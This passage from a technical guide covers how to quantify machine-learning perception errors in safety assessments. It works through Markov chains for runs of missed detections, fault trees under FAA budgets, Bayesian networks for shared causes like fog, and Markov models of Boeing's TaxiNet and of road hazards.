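Glare that comes and goes calls for a model of how errors start and stop. The simplest is a Markov chain with two states, detecting and not detecting, in which the next state depends only on the present one. Let $\alpha$ be the probability that a miss follows a hit, and $\beta$ the probability that a hit follows a miss. Then

$$p = \frac{\alpha}{\alpha + \beta}, \qquad \text{average run of misses} = \frac{1}{\beta}$$

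Two detectors can have the same $p$ but very different runs. Piazzoni and colleagues used a chain of this kind to generate the missed detections in their driving simulations.

The next table keeps $p$ at 0.1 and lengthens the runs. The failure probability is the probability of seven or more misses in a window of twelve.

| Chance that a miss follows a miss | Average run of misses | Failure to confirm | Multiple of the budget |
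|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (independent) | 1.1 images | 0.00005 | 0.25 |
| 0.2 | 1.25 images | 0.00044 | 2.2 |
| 0.5 | 2 images | 0.011 | 54 |
| 0.67 | 3 images | 0.030 | 152 |
| 0.8 | 5 images | 0.057 | 286 |
| 0.9 | 10 images | 0.081 | 407 |

If a miss follows a miss 20% of the time instead of 10%, the component exceeds its failure budget. If runs of misses average two images, or a fifth of a second at ten images a second, the failure probability is more than fifty times the budget.

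The independence assumption is even more misleading over longer windows. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) describes a car approaching a stopped vehicle. The car's tracker loses the vehicle after nine consecutive misses, and five more lead to a crash. With $p = 0.1$ and independent images, the probability that fourteen given images are all misses is 1 in 100 trillion. If misses instead come in runs averaging five images, the probability is about 1 in 180.

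To estimate the chain, the tester runs the detector on recordings of complete approaches, marks each image as a hit or a miss, and counts the transitions:

$$\hat\alpha = \frac{\text{hits followed by a miss}}{\text{hits followed by any image}}, \qquad \hat\beta = \frac{\text{misses followed by a hit}}{\text{misses followed by any image}}$$

Suppose 1,000 approaches of twelve images give 11,000 transitions. If 550 of 9,900 hits lead to a miss and 550 of 1,100 misses lead to a hit, then $\alpha$ is 0.056 and $\beta$ is 0.5, which matches the table's row for runs of two images. This count excludes transitions from the end of one approach to the start of the next. The probabilities apply only at the image rate where they were measured, so a faster camera needs new ones. Because the approaches are the independent units, the margin of error depends mainly on the number of approaches rather than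 the number of images in each.

It also helps to list isolated misses separately. *Analysis and a Solution of Momentarily Missed Detection for Anchor-based Object Detectors* (2019) defines them by the detector's confidence score, which must be at least 0.5 in the images before and after, below 0.6 in the image itself, and no more than 90% of the score in the image before. An isolated miss hardly matters to the confirmation step. Developers who remove only these misses will improve the average miss rate but leave the dangerous runs of misses unchanged.

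Motro and Ghosh show how the chain changes a tracker's estimate of whether an object still exists. In one recording, a detector misses a distant car in three consecutive images. If misses were independent with a probability of 0.05, the tracker should assign a probability of only 0.11 to the car still existing. With a chain that has the same long-run detection rate and short-lived memory, the probability is 0.875, because a second and third miss are more likely after the first.

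In practice, the chain improved tracking only modestly, raising a standard score across ten driving scenes from 86.4 to 86.6 for a strong detector and from 73.4 to 74.7 for a weaker one. Motro and Ghosh suggest that the strong detector had few unexpected misses left to explain, since their tracker already allowed for objects hidden behind others. Allowing for persistent false detections helped much more, adding 5 points for the strong detector and 14 for the weaker one. These scores average over many vehicles, so they are weak evidence about failures that occur on a few signs in 10,000.

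A chain can also underestimate the failure probability when the data mix easy and hard signs. In the example with 1% hard signs, only 12.5% of misses are followed by another miss, because most misses come from ordinary signs. A chain fitted to those data gives a failure probability of about 0.0001, half the budget, but the true figure is 0.0067. The analyst can detect this error by comparing the number of misses the chain predicts per approach with the number the tester observed. If more approaches than predicted have seven or more misses, the data probably mix easy and hard signs, and each group needs its own chain.

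### Counting whole encounters

The most direct way around these difficulties is to count failures per encounter instead of using the formula. Werling and colleagues do this in an example with a pedestrian. A sensor fails if it does not detect the pedestrian early enough for the car to stop, so the count reflects both how long an error lasts and when it occurs. They record 0, 1 and 2 failures for three sensors in 1,000 encounters, and estimate the failure probabilities as 1/1,002, 2/1,002 and 3/1,002. These estimates follow the general rule $(k+1)/(n+2)$ for $k$ failures in $n$ encounters, which gives a nonzero probability even for a sensor with no recorded failures.

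For the sign detector, an encounter is one approach, and it counts as a failure if the component does not confirm the sign in time. About 15,000 approaches without a failure would show with 95% confidence that the failure probability is below 2 in 10,000. For 99.9% confidence, about 34,500 are needed. This requires a lot of taxiing, but the image test needs 26,393 independent images, which may take nearly as many approaches to collect, and it still leaves the correlation unknown.

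Encounters can also depend on one another. A thousand approaches to the same sign on the same sunny morning provide little more evidence than one approach. The tester should vary the airport, sign, light and weather in proportions that match the intended use, and record them so that someone can later calculate the results for each condition.

### What an average over the operating conditions can hide

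Even a correct failure probability per sign can mislead if it averages over very different conditions. Suppose an airline does 95% of its taxiing by day and 5% at night. The component fails on 5 signs in 100,000 by day and 200 in 100,000 at night. The average is about 15 in 100,000, which is within the budget, but the night rate is ten times what the budget allows. A cargo operator that flies only at night would face that higher rate on every flight. Piazzoni and colleagues raise the same concern about driving systems that work acceptably in daylight but not after dark, and suggest a separate error model for each level of light.

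An aviation budget is an average probability, so some averaging is acceptable. The FAA limits this averaging in its circular by advising applicants to assume a probability of 1 that the aircraft will encounter a discrete condition it is designed for, such as flight by instruments in poor visibility. On this reasoning, a system approved for taxiing at night should meet the budget at night. The circular lists lower probabilities for some environmental conditions, and applicants can propose others if they have statistically valid data.

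The analyst has to stop splitting conditions somewhere, because any detector fails every time if the condition is "images that the detector gets wrong". A useful condition is one that a crew or an operator could recognise beforehand, such as night, rain, low sun or a particular airport. If the component exceeds its budget in such a condition, the operator can switch it off there and tell the crew. This is harder with faded paint on a single sign, since nobody may know about it until an aircraft arrives. The analyst has to estimate how common such signs are and include them in the failure probability of every condition in which they occur.

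## Placing model errors in a fault tree

A failure probability per sign covers only the ML component. The crew may also get no alert because a computer has stopped or the warning system has failed, and the aircraft enters a restricted area only if the pilot also misses the sign. A fault tree combines the probabilities of these events into the probability of one outcome.

### Gates, basic events and cut sets

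The analyst starts from an unwanted outcome, the **top event**, and asks what could directly cause it. An **OR gate** joins causes if any one of them is enough, and an **AND gate** joins causes that must all occur. The analyst then asks the same question about each cause and stops at **basic events**, which don't need to be broken down further and receive probabilities.

The FMECA worksheet can supply the basic events, a use the FAA mentions in its circular. Rows with the same next-higher effect usually go under the same OR gate.

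The tree can also reveal gaps in the worksheet. The FAA warns that an FMEA of components typically covers only the dominant failure modes. It also says that working down from the top event can point the analyst to obscure ones, such as an intermittent short circuit that defeats a monitor. For the taxiing aircraft, this approach would identify the sign hidden until the last 40 metres, which has no row in the worksheet.

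For independent events with probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_n$, the gates give

$$P_{\text{AND}} = \prod_i p_i, \qquad P_{\text{OR}} = 1 - \prod_i (1 - p_i) \approx \sum_i p_i$$

The sum is a good approximation if all the probabilities are small. If the events are dependent, the analyst has to multiply the probability of the first by the probability of the next given that the first has occurred. The US National Academies (2022) note that dependence in risk analysis mostly makes the later failure more likely, so ignoring it usually makes a system look safer than it is.

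A **minimal cut set** is a set of basic events sufficient to cause the top event, from which no event can be left out. The propagation rules for the sign detector give four minimal cut sets for entering a restricted area. In each, the pilot overlooks the sign and one other thing goes wrong: the component misses the sign in at least seven of twelve images, the detector's reports stop, the controller fails or the warning system fails. The analyst multiplies the probabilities within each cut set and adds the results.

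A hardware failure's probability depends on how long it has to occur. In one of the FAA's worked examples, a part fails at a rate of 2 in 100,000 per hour during a 2.5-hour flight, so the probability that it fails is 5 in 100,000. A second failure, which nobody would notice when it happens, has a rate of 1 in a million per hour and 10 hours to occur, so its probability is 1 in 100,000. Together the two failures form a cut set with a probability of 5 in 10 billion.

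A model's errors don't accumulate in this way. The network is no more likely to miss a sign after 1,000 hours than after one, unless the signs or the conditions have changed. A maintenance check can't restore it to a better state. The basic event for a missed sign therefore needs a probability per sign, which the analyst multiplies by the number of signs rather than the hours of service.

### The sign detector's tree

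The top event in Pai's fault tree is a malfunction of the alert. The tree does not extend to the aircraft entering a restricted area, so it leaves out the pilot. Pai instead accounts for the pilot's lookout when rating severity. This fits the FAA's position that quantifying flight crew errors is not currently feasible, although applicants may take credit for crew actions that require no exceptional skill.

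| Cause | Level in the tree | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Malfunction of the warning system's indication | Directly below the top event | Included |
| Errors in the warning system's alerting logic | Directly below the top event | Left out |
| Other random hardware failures | Combined into one event that can cause the top event | Included |
| Malfunction of the braking controller | Directly below the top event | Broken down into the next two causes |
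| Errors in the controller's alerting logic | Below the controller | Left out |
| Malfunction of the ML component | Below the controller | Included as insufficient performance |

Any one of these causes is enough, so every minimal cut set contains a single event. The ML component's malfunction covers both missed and false signs.

Pai leaves errors in conventional software out of the fault tree, following the aviation industry's recommended practice. Leaving an event out has the same effect on the calculation as giving it a probability of zero. The result is therefore the probability that hardware failures or poor model performance cause an alert malfunction, assuming the developers built the remaining software correctly.

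Pai also leaves some events out of the tree by assuming that the scene contains nothing else the detector could mistake for a no-entry sign, and that the data reach the warning system uncorrupted. An analyst who can't defend such an assumption should add its violation to the tree as a basic event.

### Dividing the budget

The budget starts with the severity class. Dmitriev and colleagues rated a malfunction of the alert as minor, which limits its probability to 1 in 1,000 per flight hour. They used their fault tree to set a limit of 4 in 10,000 per flight for signs missed because of the ML component, or 2 in 10,000 for each of two signs.

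The share of the ceiling that this allowance uses depends on how the analyst converts the ceiling to a per-flight figure. Under the FAA's rule for risks confined to one phase of flight, the ceiling becomes 1 in 1,000 per flight and the ML component receives 40% of it. If the ceiling were averaged over a four-hour flight, it would be 4 in 1,000 and the component's share only 10%. A reviewer should ask which conversion the designers used before judging whether enough of the ceiling is left for the other branches.

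Moving an event to another part of the tree can also change what its budget must cover. Pai moved missed signs from loss of the alert to malfunction, where they share a ceiling of 1 in 1,000 with false alerts instead of having their own. The budgets stayed the same. The calculations then consider only operations in which a sign is present, so the ML component's whole budget goes to missed signs. An analyst who adds false confirmations must fit them under the same ceiling. Separate trees for missing and false alerts would be clearer, because the two affect the crew differently and may need different severity classes.

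With only OR gates, a low failure probability in one branch can't make up for a very high one in another. Suppose the limit is 1 in 1,000 per flight. At the 10% miss rate used earlier, independent misses contribute a tenth of that limit. If misses come in runs averaging two images, they contribute 22 times the limit, even if the hardware never fails.

### Adding the situation

A component can miss a sign only when one is present. The analyst can represent the sign's presence as a **condition event**, a basic event that describes a circumstance rather than a failure, and join it to the component's failure with an AND gate. If an aircraft meets a no-entry sign in one taxi operation out of four, and the component fails on 2 signs in 10,000, the crew go without a needed alert in 5 operations in 100,000. If the failure figure already comes from a count per operation, the analyst should leave out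 the condition event because it would count exposure twice.

Low sun is harder to add because it can affect more than one branch. The FAA tells applicants to ensure that a condition and a failure are independent, or to account for the dependence. The invented figures below show what can happen if low sun dazzles both the camera and the pilot.

| | Low sun (5% of signs) | Other light (95% of signs) | Average |
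|---|---|---|---|
| Component fails to confirm the sign | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 6 in 100,000 |
| Pilot overlooks the sign | 1 in 10 | 1 in 100 | 1.45 in 100 |
| Both | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 million | 5.1 in 1 million |

Multiplying the two averages gives about 0.9 in a million, a sixth of the correct figure. Nearly all the danger comes from the 5% of signs with low sun, when the pilot's lookout gives the least protection.

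Adding low sun to the tree can make the result less accurate if the analyst enters it as two separate events, one above the component's failure and one above the pilot's. The calculation then multiplies by 5% twice, although the sun is low for both or for neither, and gives 0.25 in a million for low sun instead of 5 in a million. If both branches use the same event under the same name, fault-tree software can count it once, since "low sun and low sun" means only "low sun".

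The analyst can also build one copy of the tree for low sun and another for other light, each with its own probabilities, and weight the results by how often each condition occurs. This is easier to check by hand. Some dependence may remain within each copy, because the most severe glare probably makes the camera and the pilot fail more often than mild glare does.

### Should a model error have a probability?

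Pai's tree treats two programs in the same aircraft differently. The controller's alerting logic has no probability, whereas the sign detector has one.

The guidelines for airborne software avoid failure probabilities by design, as Pai notes, and rely on development assurance instead. The FAA defines this as planned and systematic work to show, with adequate confidence, that developers have found and corrected errors in requirements, design and implementation.

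Pai bases the exception for the detector on the long-run frequency of wrong outputs from a fixed model with a known mix of inputs. Pai responds to the objection that fault trees are meant for hardware failure rates by arguing that their calculations also work with probabilities, and that the tree sets requirements for the component but does not prove that the component meets them.

*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, by Heidy Khlaaf of the security company Trail of Bits, presents opposing arguments. Khlaaf wrote it in March 2023, though it reached a public preprint server only in June 2026, so it criticises the general practice and is not a reply to Pai. Khlaaf argues that hardware failure rates measure random events such as radiation damage, whereas software failures are systematic, meaning that they have a definite cause which only a change to the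 design or something similar can remove. In Khlaaf's view, treating software failures as random would be technically infeasible and would not uncover the design problems behind them. Khlaaf considers machine-learned models even less suitable for such treatment, because they behave non-deterministically and their design determines how they learn but not what they learn.

The point about non-determinism does not apply to the sign detector, which always gives the same output for the same image. Its errors are systematic, but they can still have a frequency because chance affects which images it receives. Khlaaf's own risk assessment also combines the severity of each hazard with its likelihood, while describing the failure probabilities of AI systems as an open problem. The disagreement is therefore mostly about whether anyone can obtain a sound failure probability and what it would be useful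 for.

Pai shows that the frequency exists and that an analyst may enter it in the tree. A test may still have measured it incorrectly, and it may not hold at another airport or be independent of the other basic events. Khlaaf shows that a component's failure rate does not measure the system's safety. A rate of 2 in 10,000 doesn't show whether the failures come from faded paint or low sun, so developers can't use it to decide what to fix. The rate also leaves out accidents in which every component meets its requirement.

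Pai's argument would apply equally to the controller's software, which is also a fixed rule with varying inputs. The practical reason to treat the sign detector differently is that its errors are frequent enough to measure. A developer who finds an error in the alerting logic corrects it, and the errors that remain may be too rare to measure. The sign detector's developers expect it to miss up to one image in ten even when it is finished. Leaving these misses out of the fault tree would omit what may be the largest contribution to the top event.

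The car industry already accepts numbers of this kind. *Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions to Improve the SOTIF* (2024) applies ISO 21448 to a program that plans a vehicle's path. The standard allows a supplier who does not yet know the whole vehicle to make assumptions about the component's weaknesses and how often they may occur, if the supplier documents those assumptions. Such a number is a target for the supplier, and tests still have to show that the component meets it.

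It makes sense for an analyst to enter the model's error probability in the fault tree, label it as insufficient performance rather than hardware failure, and record the operating conditions under which it holds. European regulators want such estimates to be conservative. The developers still need a rigorous process, because the probability doesn't cover mistakes in the code around the network or requirements that specify the wrong behaviour.

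### Trees that combine faults and performance limits

A large fault tree is hard to update because a change to one component can affect many branches. A component fault tree gives each component its own small tree, with connections for incoming and outgoing failures. Software joins these trees along the design's connections, as it does with the propagation rules in HiP-HOPS. *Model-Based Reliability and Safety* (2021) builds classic and component fault trees for the same systems, including one with redundant channels, and shows how to generate the classic tree from the component version. It acknowledges that it is hard to prove one technique better than another.

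In *Verification of Component Fault Trees using Error Effect Simulations*, Reiter, Zeller and colleagues (2021) list reuse as one advantage of component fault trees. They say a drawback is that the trees rely on the analyst's subjective assumptions about how failures spread, and they check those assumptions by simulating the effects of errors.

Marc Zeller of Siemens, one of the authors of that paper, extended the method to component fault and deficiency trees. These include failures of the kind that ISO 26262 covers and the performance limits that ISO 21448 covers. A deficiency corresponds to a functional insufficiency in ISO 21448, and an AND gate joins it to its triggering condition. The tree for a missing confirmation from the ML component might contain these events:

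| Event | Kind | Source of the probability |
|---|---|---|
| Detector's computer stops | Fault | Hardware records |
| Video arrives frozen | Incoming failure | The camera's own tree |
| Sun is low behind the sign | Triggering condition | Light at the airports in the operational design domain |
| Network cannot find the sign against low sun | Deficiency | Failures per sign in tests with low sun |
| Component misses a sign in other light | Remaining deficiencies | Failures per sign in the other tests |

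Either of the first two events is enough on its own, as is the last, but low sun and the network's weakness must occur together. In the earlier figures, low sun affects 5% of signs and the network fails on one in 1,000 of those, which contributes 5 failures per 100,000 signs.

The deficiency's probability of 1 in 1,000 is the share of low-sun approaches in which the component fails. It is not the chance that the network's weakness exists, since the weakness is always present. The component fails in only some low-sun approaches because they differ in angle, paint and cloud, which the label "low sun" does not describe.

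A tree that combines faults with performance limitations can find cut sets that separate analyses would miss. Suppose the aircraft also has the hypothetical map-based alert, which works without the camera. The crew then get no alert if the satellite receiver has failed and low sun hides the sign. An analysis of faults alone would include only the receiver failure, and an analysis of performance alone would include only the low sun. If the developers retrain the network, they can replace the ML component's small tree and keep those for the camera and the controller.

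Analysts can easily forget the last row of the table. They can list only the triggering conditions that someone has thought of or found in testing, and a tree with only those conditions would leave out the probability of missing a sign for an unknown reason.

### When a fault tree is no longer adequate

Shared causes are manageable when there are only a few. Five conditions that are each present or absent, such as rain, darkness and low sun, require up to 32 copies of the tree. Many conditions also have more than two states, but a basic event can only be true or false. If the analyst can't show that two failures are independent, the FAA counts them as a single failure, so an AND gate between them earns no credit.

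Conditions can also cause one another. For their invented driving system with two sensors, Gansch and colleagues compared a fault tree with a Bayesian network, which represents such dependencies. The fault tree treats small objects, hidden objects, dense traffic and distant objects as four independent conditions. In the network, dense traffic and an object's size affect how often the object is hidden. The network's gates are also slightly imperfect.

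They calculated how much a small change in each condition's probability changes the probability of a missed object. By this measure, hidden objects ranked third of the four conditions in the fault tree but first in the network. They also calculated how many times less likely a miss would be if a condition never occurred. According to the fault tree, the system would never miss an object if traffic were never dense, which is an infinite improvement, while the network gave a factor of 3.6. An engineer relying on the tree could choose the wrong condition to address and expect far too much benefit.

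The order of events also matters, but an ordinary AND gate does not represent it. Suppose a runtime monitor switches to the map-based alert when glare blinds the camera. If the monitor fails before the glare begins, nothing triggers the switch and the crew get no alert. If it fails after the glare begins, the map-based alert may already be running. An AND gate joining "monitor fails" and "glare blinds the camera" counts both cases as failures.

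Recovery causes a similar problem, because a basic event, once it occurs, normally counts as lasting for the whole period. Suppose the detector's computer stops once in 1,000 taxi operations and restarts after 20 seconds. In a ten-minute operation with one sign, the chance that it is down at any given moment is about 1 in 30,000. Entering "computer stops during taxiing" as a basic event would give 1 in 1,000 instead. The analyst can correct this by hand, as long as the restart time doesn't depend on what else has failed. The FAA recommends a Markov model when changes between a system's states are hard to represent in a fault tree.

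## When to use a Bayesian network or a Markov model

A **Bayesian network** can represent a cause that several errors share, such as fog that affects a camera, a lidar (a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses) and the driver. A **Markov model** can represent order, duration and recovery, as well as errors that change what the sensors pick up next. Both need more data than a fault tree, so an analyst should build one only for the part of the system where one of these situations occurs.

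### Fog as a shared cause

A Bayesian network is a diagram whose nodes represent variables. An arrow from one variable to another means that the second variable's probability depends on the first. Each node has a table that gives its probabilities for each combination of values of the nodes pointing to it.

For example, a car brakes for a pedestrian if either its camera or its lidar detects her. If both miss her, the driver can still brake. The Bayesian network has four nodes: weather, camera miss, lidar miss and late braking. Arrows lead from weather to the other three nodes because fog hampers the driver as well as the sensors. Arrows also lead from the two misses to late braking. The figures are illustrative.

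| | Clear (95% of encounters) | Fog (5%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera misses the pedestrian | 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.0195 |
| Lidar misses the pedestrian | 0.005 | 0.10 | 0.00975 |
| Driver brakes late if both miss | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.12 |

Within each kind of weather, the analyst multiplies the three probabilities, and then adds the results in proportion to how common each kind is:

$$0.95 \times 0.01 \times 0.005 \times 0.10 \;+\; 0.05 \times 0.20 \times 0.10 \times 0.50 \;\approx\; 0.0005$$

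The car brakes late in about 50 of every 100,000 encounters, and 99% of those cases occur in fog. A fault tree that treats the three events as independent multiplies the averages in the last column and gives 2.3 in 100,000, which is 22 times too low.

Two copies of the tree, one for clear weather and one for fog, would give the same answer as the network. The network is worth using when there are many conditions, because each node's table covers only the conditions that affect that node. A node that depends on two yes-or-no conditions needs four rows, however many other conditions the network contains.

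The analyst can also work backwards through the network. If the camera has missed a pedestrian, the probability of fog rises from 5% to 51%, and the probability that the lidar misses her too rises from about 1% to 5.4%. In the tree with independent events, the probability of a lidar miss does not change.

The weather node has its own weakness, because it treats all fog as the same. Suppose half the fog is thin, with miss probabilities of 0.05 for the camera and 0.02 for the lidar, and half is dense, with 0.35 and 0.18. The average miss probabilities in fog are still 0.20 and 0.10, but late braking rises from 50 to 80 in 100,000, even if the driver copes equally well with both kinds of fog.

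### What the causal reading adds

Gansch and colleagues use causal Bayesian networks, in which every arrow runs from cause to effect. With such a network, an analyst can calculate the effect of an **intervention**, a deliberate change to one variable. In an ordinary Bayesian network, the arrows need not run from cause to effect. For example, bright light and good detection are correlated, so a network can predict either from the other whichever way the arrow runs.

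They illustrate the difference with a camera-based detector whose misses depend on the weather and the light. Their probability tables give these miss rates:

| Light level | Miss rate when the light happens to be at this level | Miss rate if an engineer sets this level in all weather |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 8.20% | 5.75% |
| Medium | 5.27% | 5.10% |
| High | 4.76% | 5.85% |

High light looks best in the first column of figures because it usually comes with sunshine, and the detector works better in sunshine than in rain or snow at any light level. Setting the light level does not change the weather. In symbols, with $w$ for the weather and $l$ for the light level, the two columns are

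$$P(\text{miss} \mid l) = \sum_w P(w \mid l)\,P(\text{miss} \mid w, l), \qquad P(\text{miss} \mid \mathrm{do}(l)) = \sum_w P(w)\,P(\text{miss} \mid w, l)$$

The "do" marks an intervention. The second formula uses the ordinary mix of weather, as if the network had no arrow from weather to light. An engineer who relied on the first column would add a step that brightens the pictures before detection. In the example, that raises the overall miss rate from 5.5% to 5.66%, whereas moving the pictures towards medium brightness lowers it to 5.39%.

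The same confusion can exaggerate the benefit of a safety measure. In the two-sensor driving system that Gansch and colleagues also compared with a fault tree, misses are 2.5 times rarer among unobstructed objects. But removing all obstructions would make misses only about 2 times rarer, because obstructed objects also tend to be small or in dense traffic, and those problems would remain.

A causal network can also separate the routes by which one condition causes errors. For example, dense traffic hides objects from the first sensor and directly impairs the second. The direct effect on the second sensor accounts for 82% of the extra misses in dense traffic, and hidden objects account for 2%. The rest occur only when both effects are present, since the system rarely misses an object unless both sensors do. An engineer should therefore start with the second sensor.

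The figures are invented, so they show that the mistake is possible but not how often it happens. Gansch and colleagues recommend that experts draw the arrows but that the probabilities come from data, because experts' probability estimates are prone to bias. The arrows are then the part of the network least checked against data. If the experts overlook a shared cause, such as a dirty windscreen, the calculated effect of an intervention can be as misleading as a correlation.

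### Uncertain probabilities and errors of different sizes

The probabilities in a network are usually estimates, and the network can include their uncertainty. In Werling and colleagues' pedestrian example, a car has three sensors and brakes if at least two detect the pedestrian. Each sensor's unknown failure probability is a node with a range of plausible values, based on 0, 1 or 2 failures in 1,000 encounters. Averaging over these ranges gives a failure probability of 1.1 in 100,000 for the whole arrangement. Reaching the same estimate by testing the system as a single unit would take about 100,000 encounters without a failure, so knowing how the sensors combine reduces the data needed by a factor of about 100.

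The saving depends on the sensors failing independently, which Werling and colleagues assume only for a first analysis. If all the failures came from the 1% of encounters in fog and were independent within that 1%, the same test results would imply about 98 failures in 100,000. Adding a weather node would show this if the testers had recorded the weather.

A yes-or-no node suits an outright failure, such as a sensor that never reports the pedestrian, but not an error that varies in size. In the earlier braking example, a car travelling at 50 km/h with the pedestrian 15 metres ahead hits her at about 10 km/h if the detection is a quarter of a second late and at 29 km/h if it is half a second late. A node with the values "on time" and "late" would not distinguish between these delays.

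Werling and colleagues therefore model failures separately from errors and keep detection distance continuous in their simulation of the partly blocked lane. In a Bayesian network, continuous values need more data and computation. Gansch and colleagues note that modellers usually avoid this by sorting the values into a few classes or fitting a standard curve.

### Order and duration in a Markov model

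A Markov model extends the two-state chain for runs of missed images to any number of states, with a probability of moving from each state to every other. Some models move in steps, such as one per image. Continuous-time models use rates per hour, which fit hardware failures and repairs more naturally.

For the hypothetical monitor that switches to the map-based alert, a Markov model lets an analyst count only the harmful order of events. Suppose the monitor fails at a low constant rate $\lambda$ and glare begins at a low constant rate $\mu$. An AND gate gives a probability of about $\lambda\mu T^2$ that both happen over a period $T$. A Markov model has a separate state for each order, and the harmful order, "monitor failed, then glare", has about half that probability.

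A factor-of-two difference alone rarely justifies a new model. The case for one is much stronger if an error changes the system's next input, because a fault tree cannot represent a loop.

### From a confusion matrix to a moving aircraft

Boeing's experimental TaxiNet is a neural network that uses camera images to estimate how far an aircraft is from the centre line of a taxiway and which way it is heading. A controller steers the aircraft using these estimates, so a wrong estimate affects where the next image is taken, and the network may be more or less accurate there.

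Simulating every possible image is out of the question. Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, replace the camera and the network with a table of probabilities. They take these from confusion matrices, which count how often the network reports each possible answer for each true state. This is the matrix for heading, from 11,108 test images:

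| True heading | Reported as straight | Reported as left | Reported as right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 4,748 | 2,139 | 148 |
| Left | 91 | 2,010 | 0 |
| Right | 744 | 211 | 1,017 |

Dividing each count by its row total turns the matrix into probabilities. For an aircraft heading straight, the network reports "straight" with probability 4,748/7,035, or 0.675. A second matrix does the same for five classes of distance from the centre line. Let $\alpha(y \mid s)$ be the probability of report $y$ when the true state is $s$. The controller always responds to a given report in the same way, so the probability of moving from $s$ to $s'$ is the total for all the reports that lead there:

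$$P(s \to s') = \sum_{y \text{ that leads from } s \text{ to } s'} \alpha(y \mid s)$$

For an aircraft on the centre line and heading straight, the published tables and controller give a 61% chance of staying there at the next step, 12% of moving left and 27% of moving right. An aircraft that has moved right then has a 3.7% chance of turning further right, which in the model takes it past the 35-degree heading limit. An aircraft that has moved left has only a 0.004% chance of turning further left and passing the limit on that side. This is mainly because the network classifies a left heading correctly 96% of the time, but a right heading only 52%.

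An aircraft that starts in the ideal position therefore has about a 1% chance of exceeding the heading limit within two steps, nearly always to the right. The network's overall heading accuracy of 70% does not reveal this. A developer could use the result to decide which training images to add.

The 1% is a poor estimate of real risk. The model is so coarse that one wrong command shifts both the aircraft's sideways position and its heading by a whole class. It also treats errors in position and heading as independent. Păsăreanu and colleagues calculated confidence intervals to allow for the limited test data, but could do so for only four steps within two hours of computing. To get that far, they left out transitions that never occurred in the data, such as a left heading reported as right. Leaving these out made little difference in a smaller case that they could run both ways, but zero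 occurrences in 2,101 images is still compatible, at 95% confidence, with a rate of 1 in 700.

The most serious limitation is the assumption that each image is drawn independently. Păsăreanu and colleagues added a guard that rejects suspicious images, takes another picture and gives up after ten rejections in a row. It rejects 18% of images, so if rejections were independent, the probability of ten in a row would be about 3 in 100 million. If glare lasts for ten pictures, the guard may reject all of them, and the true probability is closer to the probability of such glare.

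### A separate chain for each condition

One remedy is to include the lasting condition in the model. In *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025) found that TaxiNet estimates heading correctly in 91.25% of bright images but only 53.87% of dark ones. They built a separate Markov chain for each condition.

As with the hard signs, pooling the data understates the probability of long runs of errors. If half of all taxiing takes place in the dark, the pooled error rate is 27%, and the probability of five wrong headings in a row is 0.16% if the errors are independent. With separate error rates for bright and dark conditions, the probability is about 1%, and nearly all of it comes from taxiing in the dark.

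Watson and colleagues define a scenario as a condition that lasts for a fixed number of steps, and they calculate the risk of a sequence of scenarios by multiplying the chains' matrices. If nobody knows the sequence in advance, their proof rules can still give an upper limit on the risk for any order of conditions. The method suits a taxi route that passes in and out of the shadow of buildings. However, it requires an expert to name the conditions and supply representative images of each, and it treats errors within a condition as independent from step to step.

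Another airport may not match any of the test data. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (Peper, Miao and colleagues, 2025) gives each transition a range of probabilities that fits the test data and calculates the worst case over all the ranges. It then uses data from the new environment to estimate the probability that the transition probabilities there lie inside those ranges.

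The result has two parts, which might be a 95% probability that the model covers the new airport and, if it does, at most a 2% chance of leaving the taxiway. Wider ranges improve the first figure but worsen the second. Keeping the figures separate is useful because a poor first figure calls for more data or a new model, while a poor second figure calls for a better design. Peper and colleagues tested the method only on a synthetic steering task and on a standard exercise in which a car must gain momentum to climb a hill.

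Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues (2025) also use ranges in *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification*, constructing them so that the model errs on the safe side. They tested this approach in a driving simulator, on automatic braking with YOLO11, a recent object detector.

### Road hazards and the driving policy

A Markov model can also describe the traffic in which errors occur. The road model by Popov and colleagues has eight main states, one for each combination of location (at an intersection or between intersections), speed (fast or slow) and braking (on or off). Braking represents the presence of a hazard. Each braking state contains smaller states for whether the car detected the hazard on time, detected it late or overlooked it, and for an accident, which ends the run.

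The rates of moving between the main states come from recordings of human drivers on multi-lane roads. The time a hazard stays overlooked comes from an earlier study's data and averages 0.8 seconds in fast driving between intersections and about 3 seconds in slow driving at intersections. Popov and colleagues had no data on the probability of an accident, so they tried a range of values.

Even rates estimated from data need care. A transition's rate is usually estimated by dividing the number of times it occurred by the total time spent in the state it leaves. Popov and colleagues appear to have used the average wait before each kind of transition instead. For a car passing fast through an intersection, they give a rate of 948 per hour for leaving it without braking, which happened 2,599 times in the data. They give a rate of 1,800 per hour for starting to brake while still inside it, which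 happened twice. If all the published rates out of that state compete, as they do in a standard Markov model, the car brakes there about a quarter of the time, instead of 2 times in 3,111. Popov and colleagues mention the disparity and say they initially ignored it. This disparity could make the model seriously overstate how often hazards arise at intersections.

Their main finding concerns the driving policy, the software that decides how to respond to what the car has detected, together with any safety monitors. If the policy fails once in 100,000 hours spent in hazardous situations, even when detection is on time, the probability of an accident within 9,100 hours exceeds 3%. In further runs, they also varied how often the car overlooks a hazard and how often the policy fails after a late detection, but only the policy's failure rate after timely detection made a visible difference.

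This follows largely from the values they chose. Late detections add to the accident rate in proportion to

$$P(\text{overlooked}) \times \text{policy failure rate after late detection}$$

In those runs, the first factor was at most 1 in 10,000 and the second at most 1 in 1,000 per hour. Their product is at most 1 in 10 million, a hundredth of the 1 in 100,000 for timely detection. The runs also ruled out accidents while a hazard is still overlooked, which removes the most direct way for perception to cause an accident.

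Late detections matter more if the car overlooks more hazards. With the same policy failure rates, they would matter as much as timely ones if the car overlooked one hazard in 100, and twice as much if it overlooked one in 50. Popov and colleagues call a figure of 1 in 1,000 "likely very optimistic" and say that their conclusion depends on the chosen parameters. The finding is therefore a reason not to neglect the policy once perception is very good, but it does not show that perception matters less in today's cars.

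### Driverless freight trains

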